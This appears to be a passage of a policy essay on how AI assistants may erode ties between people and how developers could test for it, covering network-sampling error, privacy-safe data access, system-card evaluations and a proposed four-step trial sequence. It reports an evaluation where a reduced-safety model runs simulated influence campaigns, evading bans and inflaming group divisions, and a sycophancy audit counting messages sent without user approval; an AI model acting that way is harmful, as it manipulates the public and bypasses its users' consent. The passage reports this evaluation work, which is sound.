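Private accounts, refused consent and partial downloads leave members and ties out of the network data, even when every label is correct. *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt, 2006) tested the effect of randomly deleting and adding members and ties in artificial networks. The accuracy of centrality scores declined smoothly as the errors increased. *Structural effects of network sampling coverage* (Smith and Moody, 2013) tested the effect of removing random members from 12 real networks, and found that betweenness scores lost much more accuracy than in-degree scores. This makes sense because a missing member takes away only one tie from each neighbour but can change the shortest paths between many other people.

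Component size can change abruptly. In a large random network, the share of members in the largest component satisfies

share = 1 − e^(−average ties × share)

In a network with randomly placed ties and an average of two ties per member, the largest connected component contains about 80% of members. If 30% of members are missing at random, the rest have 1.4 visible ties on average, and the component contains only 51% of them. If half are missing, the average falls to one and the large component practically disappears. With an average of ten ties per member, losing 30% of members would barely change the share. A sparse network of close friends is therefore much easier to mistake for a fragmented one than a dense network of follows is.

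Both papers removed members at random, but people are not missing from real data at random. For example, people who confide in an AI companion may be less willing to share their data, and theirs are the ties researchers most want to see.

### Collecting less

Filling every gap in the data would mean collecting data on people who never agreed to it, because a tie always involves someone else. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, a Facebook quiz app collected data about its users and their friends. Deleting names only partly helps. An account with 1,317 followers that follows 212 others may be the only one with those counts, so anyone who looks them up could find the account in the data. If the data also included private messages, that would reveal whom the account's owner talks to. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that such data needs strict safeguards, but note that others can't easily check a team's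 results if it can't share its data.

Name-generator surveys avoid collecting the whole network, but they can't measure betweenness or the size of the largest component. Online surveys also attract bots. Neal and Neal (2025), in *My closest relationship is with “Yur Mama”*, excluded 4,282 respondents, 17% of their sample, for naming invalid contacts or giving inconsistent answers. The exclusions barely changed the sample's demographics and brought one estimate closer to an outside benchmark, which suggests that most of them were correct.

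Alternatively, the data can stay with the platform. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, says Article 40 allows access through "secure processing environments". Researchers could run their code there and take away only a few statistics for each community, calculated with and without the AI accounts. The platform would have to refuse some combinations of statistics, because comparing the number of ties in a group with and without one person reveals how many ties that person has in the group. Researchers would also rely on the platform's own AI labels, which they could test by asking the platform to classify accounts whose status they already know.

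Known error rates allow a simple correction when the question is only how many accounts are AI:

AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the network of 10,000, this gives (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or exactly 5%. But if the false alarm rate could be from 4% to 6%, the answer could be anywhere from 3.9% to 6.1%.

Ties need a longer procedure, because it matters which accounts the detector gets wrong:

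1. Test the detector on accounts of known status, separately for quiet, active and very active ones.
2. Use the error rates to draw a random set of labels that could plausibly be the true one.
3. Remove the accounts labelled AI and calculate the statistic before and after the AI arrived.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and again with higher and lower error rates.
5. Report the whole range of results.

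Checking a random sample of unflagged accounts by hand is a poor substitute for step 1. Of 500 such accounts in the example, only about three would be AI, too few to estimate how many the detector misses. The range in step 5 may also be too wide to be useful. If assortativity appears to rise by 0.04, but the change could be anywhere from −0.02 to +0.10 under plausible labels, there isn't enough evidence to tell whether people have become more likely to connect with others like themselves.

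## What do tests before release measure, and what would have to be added?

Developers know what they are about to release and can test it before anyone depends on it, whereas outsiders have to guess which accounts are AI. Developers publish many of the results in system cards, the long documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It came out on 1 September, two days before OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

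### What the system cards test

Both companies test for social effects. The table lists some of the main tests and the unit that each one scores.

| Social effect | Developer | Unit tested | What the score records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias | Anthropic | Two replies to opposing requests | Whether the replies are similar in depth and quality |
| Response to suicidal users | Anthropic | One reply, or one conversation with a simulated user | Whether the model responds safely |
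| Sycophancy | Anthropic | One session with a simulated user | Excessive praise, agreement or contrition |
| Help with influence operations | Anthropic | One conversation with a simulated user | Whether the model helps |
| Running an influence campaign | Anthropic | One campaign on a simulated platform | How well the model carries it out |
| Emotional reliance among under-18s | OpenAI | The model's response to a difficult example based on real use | Whether it follows OpenAI's standards for teenagers |

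None of these tests measures a tie between two people. In Anthropic's longer test conversations about suicide, an older Claude model plays the person in distress. Anthropic trains its models to point such people towards helplines, professionals, friends or family when appropriate. A grader can check whether the model suggested calling a friend, but the test can't show whether a person would make the call, because the user is simulated.

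OpenAI trains its model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real-world relationships. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests of emotional reliance in October 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on the version for under-18s. OpenAI warns that the tests use difficult cases, so the scores don't measure how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. They also don't measure what a teenager does after the model replies. If the model urges a girl to talk to her mother, she might come back to ChatGPT the following evening instead.

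The political test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, and Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness. If Ana and Chloe, who disagree about closing their street to cars, each asked it to help argue their case, it would probably help both equally well. But because they had its help, each might not hear the other side from a neighbour.

To test for sycophancy, one Claude model probes the new model in about 4,100 sessions and another scores the results on several dozen scales. One scale covers messages that the model sends to other people without the user's approval. But if Ana lets her agent write to Ben and Ben gradually stops replying, that scale would not record it. Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots of this audit, including scenarios with several AI systems but not scenarios with several people.

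The influence campaign comes closest to a network test. The model runs a campaign on simulated platforms for several simulated weeks. It can open accounts, post and track results, and must deal with bans and rate limits. In one scenario it tries to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and in the other it looks for divisions between demographic groups and inflames them. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, while the fully trained version refused both tasks.

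Those scores measure how well the model executed the campaign. If the simulated users can follow and reply to each other, Anthropic could also record their ties before and after the campaign with little extra effort. The change in assortativity would then show whether the second campaign had left the groups less connected to each other, though only in a simulation.

Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic announced its new models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews their system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which still has sections on influence campaigns and the behavioural audit. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

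### Why good results for each user don't add up

Suppose Ana and Ben work at the same company and keep in touch only because each sometimes needs the other's help. Ana asks Ben about contracts, and Ben asks Ana about spreadsheets. Once they are talking, they also discuss their holidays and who is about to leave the company. Either kind of question alone would be enough to keep them in touch.

Now the company tests an assistant that gives excellent advice on both subjects. If only Ana has it, Ben still asks her about spreadsheets, and if only Ben has it, Ana still asks him about contracts. In each test, answers improve and the tie survives, so adding up the two results would suggest that no tie is lost when both have it. But when both have the assistant, they stop asking each other and the tie lapses.

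If every tie in a large company works this way and a random share p of the staff have the assistant, then

share of ties lost = p²

A trial with 10% of staff would destroy 1% of the ties. If all staff used the assistant, the company would lose every tie, not the 10% predicted by multiplying the trial result by ten. Real colleagues have other reasons to talk, so the actual loss would be smaller. Still, the assistant could pass every test in the table above and cause such a loss, because its advice was good throughout.

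### What the frameworks and laws ask for

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, divide safety tests into three layers. Capability tests measure what a system produces on its own. Human-interaction tests measure what happens to people who use it, and systemic-impact tests measure its effects on society, the economy and the environment. Most of the tests they reviewed were capability tests.

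By this classification, the tests in the table are mainly capability tests, even those about emotional reliance, because they score what the model produces. OpenAI's four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab belongs in the second layer. Ana and Ben's case is harder to place, because two colleagues aren't society as a whole, but a study of either one as a user would miss what happened to them. It fits the framework only if the third layer includes very small groups.

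Two sets of duties in European law might apply. The first comes from the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which concerns distorting people's beliefs or behaviour.

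Anthropic's compliance framework for this code and a Californian law sets two levels of concern for manipulation. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, but OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers that April. The capability assessments in OpenAI's November card cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The code also asks developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public mental health and to society as a whole. A widespread loss of friendships could arguably count. One obstacle is that the AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, old model could reduce contact between coworkers just as much, for example by explaining a spreadsheet to someone who would otherwise have asked a colleague.

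The second set, in the DSA, fits better because its duties apply to the service, whichever model it uses. Very large platforms and search engines must assess systemic risks every year, and also before they launch a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. For these assessments to cover lost friendships, the losses would probably have to count as harm to well-being, as with requests for data. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had made such an assessment before it added Grok's functions. The investigation mainly concerned illegal content, such as sexualised fake images.

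So there is already a legal duty to assess possible effects in advance when an AI participant joins a large platform. But neither law specifies a network measure, and a platform could probably write an acceptable assessment without counting any network ties.

### A sequence of four tests

To catch the loss of ties like Ana and Ben's, a developer could take four steps. Each has a precedent in some form, but nobody seems to have combined them into a procedure for deciding whether to release an assistant.

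| Step | What to measure | Decision | Precedent | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trials with groups | Ties that people form and keep when they can change partners | Continue or redesign | Chat-room and cooperation experiments | Making a release depend on the result |
| 2. Simulation | Whether the effect changes with the number of users or the simulation's settings | Which designs and communities to try next | Anthropic's simulated campaigns, robustness audits | Checking the simulation against step 1 |
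| 3. Release by community | The human-only graph in early and waiting communities | Extend, change or withdraw | Microfinance in Hyderabad | Doing the same with an AI assistant |
| 4. Monitoring | The same statistics at regular intervals | Investigate, then restrict if necessary | Monitoring of models for misbehaviour | Monitoring of ties between people |

The first step would be a trial in which groups of perhaps twelve people do tasks that are easier if they share what they know. People could choose a new partner in every round. Some groups would have the assistant, some an ordinary reference book, and some neither. The reference book is included because any good source of answers might reduce the number of questions people ask each other.

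The researchers would then switch everything off and give people a free half-hour, to see who talked to whom. At the end, each person would privately list the others they wanted to stay in touch with, and the researchers would pass on contact details between people who had listed each other. A month later, they would ask which pairs had been in contact. Contact after a month would be a much better sign of a tie than sharing a chat room for three minutes.

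The decision should not depend on whether the trial finds a statistically significant loss, because a small trial usually won't find one. It makes more sense to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and ask whether the trial has ruled out anything worse:

pass if estimated change − 1.96 × standard error > −limit

Suppose the limit is 5% of ties. One trial estimates a loss of 1% with a standard error of 3 percentage points. That loss isn't statistically significant, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as 6.9%, so the assistant doesn't pass. Another trial estimates a significant loss of 2% with a standard error of 1 point. The assistant passes because the true loss is unlikely to exceed 4%. Developers therefore have a reason to run large trials, since an assistant with no effect has an 80% chance of passing only if the standard error is at most 5/2.8, or about 1.8 points.

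**Simulation.** A group trial shows what happens among twelve people, most of whom use the assistant as the experiment intends. The second step would estimate what happens when 5%, 30% or all of a larger community has it. Coverage matters because it changed the direction of the effect in the Honduran villages. Before using the simulation, the developer should check that it reproduces the results of step 1 and still does so when the prompts and settings change.

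The simulation would only help choose which designs and levels of coverage to try next. A developer with too many designs to try on people could also run a rough simulation before step 1.

In the third step, the developer would survey a set of communities, such as offices, student halls or towns, then give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of them. The other half would get it later, perhaps after a year. The surveys would include people who never use the assistant.

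Tests of this kind are getting harder to run because most offices already have some AI. A company that adds another chatbot would measure only the effect of that addition. The method is more useful for new types of product. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card that covers "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. An agent that handles errands all day could remove many more small contacts between people than a chatbot that waits for questions, even though both use the same model.

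Developers could begin by measuring these effects on their own staff. OpenAI restricted use of Astra inside the company for a period before making it widely available there as a coding agent. Surveying staff before and after about whom they ask for help would have added little work. AI researchers are an unusual group to generalise from, but they also meet informally at work.

**Monitoring.** After full release, the developer or platform would recalculate a few statistics on the human-only graph, such as the share of last year's ties that still exist, the number of new ties and homophily between groups. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, so monitoring on a large scale is feasible. But tracking these statistics would require data on people's relationships, not just the model's behaviour, which raises privacy problems.

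Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With four statistics a month and the usual 5% threshold, there are 48 checks a year, and about 2.4 of them will raise an alarm by chance. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 91%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% per check would reduce that chance to about 5%, but smaller changes would be missed. Keeping a few communities without the product for longer would help by providing a comparison.

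If segregation outlasts its cause, as it sometimes did in Asikainen and colleagues' model, an alarm may come too late for the damage to be undone. This is a good reason to make the delay in step 3 long, when half of the communities still have their old ties.

### Does structure belong to the platform?

A developer could object that it only makes the model, and that whether people lose touch with each other depends on where the model appears, who can see its answers and how an algorithm ranks them. Weidinger and colleagues partly support this view. They give model developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities and application developers the main responsibility for evaluating human interaction, with a larger role for public bodies in assessing systemic impact.

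In Anthropic's own tests, too, the model's behavior depended heavily on the product. In the longer conversations about suicide, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model) and 94% of the time with the one from Anthropic's chat service. The samples are small, with margins of error of 14 and 7 points, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A test without the system prompt would therefore have been a poor guide to how the model behaves with users of the chat service.

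This is an argument for testing products, and it doesn't exempt the large developers. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own chat services, and a private assistant has no separate platform that could do the testing instead. X and Grok have the same owner. The objection is stronger when a small company builds a companion app on another company's model, because the model's developer can't foresee every such app and the small company can't afford trials in a hundred towns. A reasonable compromise would be to require group trials only for products with many users, and to have the developer supply a tested reference design that smaller companies can copy.

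### Slow effects and fast releases

Friendships change over years, while GPT-6.2 came out about eleven weeks after GPT-6 and Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1. At that pace, a year-long trial would cover about five versions of a model, and the first would have been replaced well before the trial had a result.

The trial could instead randomise access to the product, whichever version is current. It would then measure the effect of having an assistant for a year, which an office needs to know before buying one. Short group trials could check whether each new version behaves very differently from the last. But no test before release can rule out slow effects. A survey of the Karnataka villages after one month of lending, instead of years later, might have shown no effect.

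Steps 1 and 2 can therefore show only that an assistant doesn't cause a large loss quickly. Describing it as "safe for social networks" because it passed them would be misleading.

### Is a more divided network always worse?

Some ties are worth losing even though the network becomes more fragmented, as when a woman blocks an abusive former partner and his friends, or a teenager leaves a group chat full of bullies. People with a rare disease may be much better off after an assistant helps them find each other, even though homophily rises. In the 2020 cooperation game, the bots that separated cooperators from defectors produced the most cooperation.

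A simple ceiling on modularity would penalise all of these changes. The surveys in step 3 should therefore ask people about the ties they have lost, including whether they wanted to lose them and whether anything has replaced them. If the two people disagree, for example because Ben misses Ana but Ana is relieved, the researcher should record both answers. If modularity rose but few people regretted their losses, that would be a reason to look more closely. Many regretted losses would be a reason to stop, even if modularity hadn't changed.

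Ties matter because of what people get from them, so if people are healthier, less lonely and better at their jobs, there is little reason to worry about their betweenness. A developer who measured well-being properly would need the graph mainly to explain the results.

But measuring well-being properly requires nearly the same design. The developer would still have to compare whole communities and survey non-users to catch losses like those in the microfinance villages. A survey of well-being may also miss a loss that a survey of ties can pick up early. Someone who has drifted away from their neighbours, for example, may feel fine until they break a leg and need help.

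### Who should set the limit?

At present, developers mostly set their own limits. Under the code of practice, they define the levels of risk they will accept, and the European Commission's AI Office can question them. Under the DSA, a platform assesses its own risks and an outside auditor reviews the work each year.

Anthropic set the threshold for the influence-campaign test, ran the test and decided how to interpret an unclear result. Its upper level of concern is a model that can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships and exploit people's trust. The version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored in the range Anthropic associates with this level. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and the targets were simulated. Both reasons are fair, and the released model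 refused the tasks.

It is even less obvious that the developer should decide what loss of ties is acceptable. A developer can estimate that an assistant reduces the number of ties in an office by 4% and saves everyone two hours a week, but its expertise doesn't settle whether the time saved is worth the lost ties. The people in the office can judge that better. Before a trial, they could agree on the largest loss they would accept, and those who don't plan to use the assistant would also have a vote. This would also work in schools and student halls.

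It wouldn't work for X or Instagram, where millions of people in different countries share one network. A regulator would have to set a default limit for these platforms, and it has very little evidence to base one on. For the next few years, it might do better to regulate the procedure. Large developers would have to publish their limit before the trial and the results afterwards, whatever they were, and explain any decision to release a product that had failed.

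Companies will also be tempted to meet any numerical limit by raising the number of ties without strengthening relationships. An assistant could remind every user to send a colleague a birthday message, for example, and each message would count as a tie. Whoever sets the limit should base it on a survey that asks people whom they would go to for help, and the developer should not run that survey.
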